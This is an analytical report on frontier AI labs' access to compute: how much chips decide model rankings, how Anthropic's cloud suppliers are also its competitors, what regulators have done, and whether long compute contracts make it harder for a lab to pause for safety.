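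AI systems that do research also run on chips, which affects how much an advantage in compute matters. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, measured at API prices. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats it as a serious possibility that such agents could speed up AI research without new hardware, and calls a shortage of compute the best objection. Whitfill and Wu's model supports that objection if σ, which measures how easily research labor can substitute for compute, is below 1. Progress on a fixed stock of chips would then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible.

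*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a lab that divides research tasks between people and copies of its AI. The tasks are complements, so the ones only people can do limit the gains from automating the rest. A better AI does more work per chip and leaves fewer tasks that only people can do. A lab with many chips but a weak AI would gain less from automation than one whose AI can take over more of the tasks. But the paper's model leaves out the compute that experiments use, so it can't show how much a shortage of chips would slow either lab.

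### Did usage limits send customers to rivals?

A lab that runs short of compute can also lose ground by turning users away. Dario Amodei preferred that risk to overbuying and going bankrupt, according to Tech Brew.

Anthropic seems to have lost little business to its tighter limits, which lasted from 26 March to early May. Its annualised revenue was about $30 billion when they began and was approaching $45 billion by May. OpenAI, which had advertised more generous limits, also grew fast, from $25 billion in February to more than $40 billion in July. But that growth doesn't look like the result of large numbers of people leaving Claude.

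These totals can't show how many users switched, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that the subscription limits didn't affect. If the limits had cost Anthropic a tenth of its subscription revenue over the first nine months of 2026, the loss would have been about $0.7 billion, or 2% of total revenue, which would hardly be visible in the totals. Later losses could be greater, because a programmer who gets used to Codex at home may ask for it at work.

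Users also had few places to go. OpenAI and Google were limiting some of their own users that spring, and Axios judged in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. In Futurum's November survey, companies using Claude reported blocked work far more often than those using ChatGPT or Gemini. That result is more worrying for Anthropic than the events of the spring, because limits hurt a lab most when its rivals have spare capacity. But the survey covered delays, not switching. Weekly subscriber numbers from each lab, before and after a change in limits, would show whether users switched, but the labs don't publish them.

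### Success pays for chips

A lab's compute and standing would rise together even if compute did nothing to improve its models, because successful labs can afford more compute. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and in April it signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google. Epoch AI likewise says that fast revenue growth gives OpenAI and Anthropic the means to take a larger share of the world's compute.

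A lab can also get chips because investors expect it to succeed. Epoch AI noted that lenders put up much of the money for Anthropic's chips and buildings before its revenue jumped, so they were betting on future growth. A lab may therefore get its chips before its best models appear because investors correctly guessed how good those models would be. This means that chips arriving first doesn't prove they put the lab ahead.

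Many companies that sell compute have weak models, but the weakness often came first. Grok had lost most of its ground before SpaceX found its first compute customer, and Amazon invested in Anthropic more than a year before it introduced its Nova models.

Talent is hard to separate from compute because good researchers go where they can run experiments. Mark Zuckerberg promised Meta's recruits "by far the greatest compute per researcher". If the people he hired improved Meta's models, some of that improvement is due to the compute that attracted them. Focus depends less on compute. Anthropic concentrated on coding, while OpenAI also had to serve a billion ChatGPT users and Google had to keep Search running. That choice probably did more for Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 than any difference in compute.

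Good algorithms spread between labs within months, through published papers, departing staff and the models themselves. This helps labs that are behind and hides the effect of compute, since a lab with few chips can copy what another lab used many chips to discover.

### Deciding the order or setting the entry price

The best evidence that compute determines how labs rank is that the three labs with the most compute made all 13 models that have set a new record on the ECI since September 2024. OpenAI, which had the most compute in Epoch's estimates, made ten, Google made two and Anthropic made one. DeepSeek and Moonshot have come close while spending far less, but that is easier once another lab has shown what works. On this view, more compute lets a lab reach each advance a few months earlier.

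A lead of a few months may be worth a lot. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, although their best models are only months behind. Prices, trust and access to foreign customers explain part of the revenue gap. A lead could also grow if AI speeds up AI research. In a 2025 passage quoted by Whitfill and Wu, Amodei wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

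OpenAI's ten records partly reflect how often it releases models, since some beat its own previous model by less than a point. Anthropic took the lead in June, having started the year with about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI. In mid-August Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, above the best public models from Google, Meta and SpaceX, though Moonshot almost certainly had far less compute than any of them. The gap between the leader and the weakest of the five American labs also narrowed, from 13.7 points at the end of 2024 to 7.3 in August 2026.

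Compute therefore seems to be mostly a minimum requirement for setting records. Among the labs that meet it, a difference of 1.5 to 1 is too small to predict which will be ahead in a given month, and people, focus and release dates matter more. Having enough compute doesn't guarantee a place at the top, as Meta found with Llama 4.

The amount of compute a lab needs to compete keeps rising, though. If a lab held its compute constant for a year while its rivals quadrupled theirs, it would have a quarter of what they had. At 7 points per doubling, that could put it as much as 14 points, or about a year, behind. The gap would probably be smaller, because the lab could still copy its rivals' methods. None of the five labs has tried holding its compute constant, since all were still adding chips in 2026, including the ones that were renting some out.

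## What power does a supplier hold when it is also a rival?

A lab must keep ordering compute to stay competitive, and much of the compute available to it comes from companies that make their own models. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each supply Anthropic with compute, own shares in it and make competing models. Zinner points out that they also sell Claude to their cloud customers and buy it for their own use or products.

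Anthropic describes these ties to investors mostly as a strength, because the clouds' sales networks reach customers it would struggle to reach alone. But according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, it also warns that relying on a few partners can cause conflicts of interest and hurt its access to compute. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a share-sale filing, so the warning doesn't show that any supplier has caused these problems.

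### Price and information

In 2025 Anthropic made 47% of its sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds, up from 11% in 2023. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports a share of 48% for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic paid the two clouds about $351 million in 2025 for distributing Claude, or 16 cents per dollar of those sales. At the same rate, it would have paid about $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

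張 (2026), in *AI新創 Anthropic 陷入雲端多角戀*, reports that Amazon takes half of the gross profit on the Claude it sells, after Anthropic has paid for the cloud services. Under those terms, Amazon's cut would grow as Claude became cheaper to run, from about 20 cents per dollar of sales at Anthropic's 2025 margin of 40% to more than 40 cents at the 85% margin of early 2026. 張 mixes new reports with old ones, and Anthropic may well have renegotiated since.

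Amazon and Google have less power over the price of compute that Anthropic has already ordered, because the contracts cover years of supply. They have more power when Anthropic needs extra compute. Patience argues that the big clouds own most of the capacity, which gives them a lot of influence over Anthropic's costs and therefore over what everyone who builds on Claude pays.

Cloud providers can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Anthropic warns that this could influence how much compute the providers give it and how hard they promote Claude. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of the money that customers owed Anthropic. A cloud provider that bills for Claude knows which companies use it and how much they spend, which would help Google sell Gemini to them. A lab's compute orders reveal how much it expects to grow two or three years ahead. There is no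 public evidence that a cloud provider has misused this information, but misuse would be hard for an outsider to detect.

### Place in the queue

In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, from a leaked draft filing, that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. dpa-AFX and Begeek's *Anthropic dépense des sommes colossales, mais manque toujours de puissance de calcul* (2026) linked this to the three companies increasingly seeing Anthropic as a competitor. Both were summarising the Journal's article, so they count as one source.

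Anthropic probably had trouble getting capacity, but it is unclear whether the clouds held it back because it was a rival. All three clouds were short of chips that autumn, which affected every customer. Google puts its own research first and Microsoft puts Copilot first, so an outside customer would have had to wait even if it sold no AI. Showing that rivalry was the reason would require finding a customer of similar size that asked at the same time, offered the same terms and got more capacity.

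However, Anthropic's contracts with Google and Microsoft seem to have grown. According to 張, its commitments in the confidential draft were $111.1 billion to Google and $31.4 billion to Microsoft. Sean reports that the minimums were $121.3 billion and $44.9 billion by 2 November. If the figures count the same things, the two companies sold Anthropic almost $24 billion more compute within a couple of months of its complaint. Much of that compute may be for later years, though, which would not help a lab that is short of chips this winter.

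Signed contracts only partly protect Anthropic's place in the queue. Sean notes that a cloud provider is paid only as it delivers the capacity. A provider that delivers late gives up revenue, but it may lose very little overall if it can use the same chips for its own products in the meantime.

### Choice of chip and notice to leave

A lab that uses Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips depends more on its supplier than one that uses Nvidia's chips, which dozens of companies rent out. A lab that tunes its models to Trainium can get more of those chips only from Amazon, at least until Amazon starts offering them outside its own data centres at the end of 2027. Anthropic has limited this risk by writing software for four makers' chips, but moving a large workload still takes time and engineers.

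PitchBook (2026), a firm that researches private companies for investors, estimated in June that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, or between two and four months' rent under the original contract. The estimate is probably too low now, because Anthropic has since rented much more.

SpaceX can end the contracts on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic could be out of the first site by early April and the second by the end of May, but Anthropic expects nearly all of its payments for conditional capacity to come after September. Its firm long-term payments rise sooner, from $5.2 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to an average of $7.3 billion a quarter in 2027. SpaceX's full rent is about $9.3 billion a quarter. If that is three times the long-term price, the same chips would cost about $3.1 billion elsewhere,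 and the extra $2.1 billion of firm supply would replace roughly two thirds of what Anthropic lost. Losing the sites would be painful in a shortage, but much less so if rents keep falling and Anthropic really is handing chips back.

### Money with conditions

The suppliers' investments also give them some leverage, though not through votes. Anthropic's contracts cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, unless the investor waives its own cap. Strategic partners hold mainly non-voting shares, according to the cover of Anthropic's filing, and the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

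Google may provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion in further financing, depending partly on whether Anthropic meets targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses them. Anthropic says it has historically beaten the targets, so Google's right to defer matters mainly if Anthropic's growth stalls, which is also when Anthropic would most need the cash.

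Amazon has a different protection. It can recover its $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic by keeping money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. This matters little for now, because the loans convert into shares and Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion in September. Amazon would want its cash back only if Anthropic had lost nearly all its value.

### Has a supplier ever cut off a rival lab?

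There doesn't seem to be a public case in which a company switched off chips that a rival lab was already using. The nearest examples involve delays in supplying compute. In October 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told shareholders that Microsoft wasn't providing compute fast enough. OpenAI couldn't freely buy compute elsewhere until Microsoft loosened their exclusive deal in January 2025.

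In that dispute, Microsoft was unwilling to build as much as OpenAI wanted, but it doesn't seem to have been trying to hold the lab back. It owned a large stake in OpenAI and depended on its models for Copilot, so it had good reason to want OpenAI to succeed. The effect on OpenAI was much the same as if it had been, and exclusivity made it worse. OpenAI still depended heavily on Microsoft in 2025, when about 81% of its cost of revenue went to the company, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

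Labs have cut rivals off from their own models. In June 2025 Anthropic took away most of the direct Claude capacity used by Windsurf, a coding start-up, with less than a week's notice, after reports that OpenAI would buy the company. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of compute. A supplier that is short of compute has to turn some customers away, and competitors are the easiest to refuse. That August Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's own access, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms of service.

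The absence of cases on the compute side is only mildly reassuring, because frontier labs have rented from direct rivals on this scale for only a year or two. A supplier could also hurt a lab without switching anything off, by selling next year's capacity to another customer and blaming the shortage.

### What holds the suppliers back

A supplier that depends on Anthropic's money would hurt itself by cutting Anthropic off. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of Anthropic's commitment to each supplier with that supplier's revenue.

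| Supplier | Its own competing models | Anthropic's yearly commitment, as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale | None | About 23 times its revenue |
| SpaceX | Grok | 63% |
| Broadcom | None | 39% |
| Akamai | None | 39% |
| Alphabet (Google) | Gemini | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | MAI | 2.1% |
| Amazon | Nova | 1.5% |

SpaceX is the only company in the table that both competes with Claude and depends heavily on Anthropic's money. Its largest customer, reportedly Anthropic, brought in 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter. The other suppliers that need Anthropic most aren't its rivals. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could lose all of Anthropic's spending with little effect on their accounts, especially during a shortage, when other customers would take the chips.

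Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are a stronger restraint on withholding chips. Amazon carried its position at $238.7 billion at the end of September. Its valuations per share imply about 3.5 billion shares if all the notes converted, or about 19% of Anthropic at its listing value of nearly $1.5 trillion. If withholding chips cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, Amazon would lose about $24 billion on paper, more than twice what Anthropic must spend with it in an average year. Google's stake is smaller, and Gemini is worth far more to Google than Nova is to Amazon, so Google's shares restrain it less.

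Anthropic also buys from many companies. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said this gives it more room for error than a smaller lab has. But he distinguished capacity under contract from capacity with power, permits and working machines. Anthropic told investors that some of its newer suppliers have short operating records, and these are the ones it would turn to if a big cloud failed to supply it. Having several suppliers gives a lab bargaining power only if at least one has chips to spare.

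Leasing data centers directly from developers removes a rival from part of a lab's supply chain. In September The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reported that Anthropic was in early talks for up to a gigawatt from a developer that Apollo mostly owns, as part of a major effort to rely less on cloud providers. But the lab still needs accelerators, and their supplier may also be a rival. Many of the chips in the buildings Anthropic leases itself are Google's TPUs, and Morningstar mentions reports that Nvidia is building competing models too.

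### What competition authorities have done

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships, and in January 2025 its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. According to the report, the cloud companies had received shares, rights to part of the labs' revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to be the exclusive supplier. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud.

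FTC staff mainly worried that the partnerships could make compute and engineers harder for other developers to get, make it costly for a lab to change clouds, and give the cloud company sensitive technical and business information that its competitors lacked. Staff didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Two of the five commissioners objected to part of the report, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became the FTC's chair three days after the report came out.

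Regulators in the UK and the EU mostly asked the narrower question of whether the investor had gained enough influence over the lab for the deal to count as a merger.

| Authority | Deal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UK, September 2024 | Amazon and Anthropic | Outside its powers, partly because Anthropic's UK sales were too small |
| UK, November 2024 | Google and Anthropic | Google had not gained material influence |
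| UK, March 2025 | Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft had influence but had not gained control |
| European Commission, 2024 | Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft had not gained lasting control |

The reason for the Amazon decision probably no longer applies. At the time, the UK authority could review a deal on the basis of sales only if the target's British sales exceeded £70 million, a threshold that has since risen to £100 million. Anthropic had sales of about $33 billion worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, so a British share of even 1% would be well over the new threshold. A new purchase of shares might therefore qualify for review, although influence is harder to prove when the shares are non-voting.

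Merger rules also don't cover most of the power described above. Amazon could put Anthropic at the back of a queue without controlling it. A lab challenging a refusal to supply would have to rely on other laws, which are hard to satisfy. US courts generally let a company choose its customers, with narrow exceptions. In the EU, the Bronner judgment of 1998 requires the refused customer to show that the input is indispensable, that refusal would probably eliminate it as a competitor, and that the supplier has no good justification. A lab with eight or more suppliers would find that hard, and a real shortage of chips is a good justification.

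Authorities have since looked at cloud markets more broadly. In July 2025 the UK authority recommended an investigation that could lead to special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. That November the European Commission opened investigations into whether their clouds should come under its Digital Markets Act, which regulates very large platforms. Both inquiries mainly concern how easily ordinary customers can switch clouds. Easier switching would help a lab, but it wouldn't determine who gets scarce accelerators.

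A lab short of money may prefer a rival's investment, despite the complications, to no investment. In November 2024 the US Justice Department, which had won a monopoly case against Google over Search, proposed making Google sell its AI stakes, including its shares in Anthropic. Anthropic told the court that a forced sale would lower the company's value and make it harder to raise money. The department dropped the proposal in March 2025.

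### Contracts and the freedom to slow down

Compute contracts could make it harder for a lab to slow down if it thinks its next model is dangerous. Most of the cloud agreements in Anthropic's draft, worth roughly $450 billion, can't be cancelled, according to EconoTimes' *WSJ Reports Anthropic's Potential AI Computing Spend Could Reach $750 Billion* (2026).

Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) argues that the contracts discourage caution. A company that has installed expensive chips has strong reasons to keep them busy. Lenders have put up money based on a lab's promise to pay rent, so a slowdown would also disrupt loan repayments and chip orders. Each new data centre adds more companies that would lose from a slowdown.

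However, if Anthropic stopped training more capable models, it could use the freed chips to serve its existing ones. Many of its business customers were still running into limits in November and would presumably use more if they could. Based on its spending in the first half of the year, moving a quarter of Anthropic's research compute to customers would raise its serving capacity by up to two thirds. During a shortage, a pause in training could therefore raise revenue for a while, but revenue would fall later as rivals released better models and customers left.

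A lab can also hold back a finished model under these contracts. In April 2026, the month it promised Amazon more than $100 billion, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic was short of serving compute at the time, so it probably gave up less by limiting access than it would have if compute had been plentiful.

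Withdrawing a model that customers already pay for would be much harder. Anthropic's revenue would fall at once but its bills would not, and Google might then defer part of its financing. Still, Anthropic has enough cash to survive a withdrawal lasting some months.

The contracts are likely to constrain Anthropic more from 2028, when its payments are based on the assumption that revenue roughly triples. A lab that had paused for a year would be less likely to have grown that much. Anthropic also keeps some flexibility by committing to accelerators late, and each chip order it adds reduces that flexibility.

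Safety research could use some of the chips too. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, argued in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that a lab could build an AI about as good at safety research as a person, then run it with a great deal of compute. If that works, a lab could put almost any spare capacity into safety research; otherwise, the number of good researchers and ideas would limit how many chips the research could use well.

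OpenAI's experience shows that a lab can have chips without allocating them as promised. In 2023, it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to that share. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and said it had been struggling for compute. OpenAI's managers preferred other uses for the chips, and long contracts weren't the obstacle.

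Anthropic's leaders have more legal room to choose caution than most. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public's interests and its stated purpose of responsible AI development. An independent trust can elect a majority of its directors, and neither its suppliers nor its new shareholders could outvote the founders. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development on its own, and that it plays down how much it would give up for safety.

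In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. Kaplan gave competition as the reason, telling Time that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors raced ahead. He didn't mention compute bills, though a company would be unlikely to advertise that motive. Anthropic had signed only a small part of its current compute commitments by then, so the contracts probably weren't the main reason. But they do make it less likely that the company will reverse the decision.

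Amodei has called for governments to be able to block dangerous systems, which would also constrain Anthropic's rivals. Scarce compute strengthens his argument somewhat. If Anthropic paused alone and gave up chips to save money, its competitors would be the most likely to take them, and some of its suppliers could use them for their own models.
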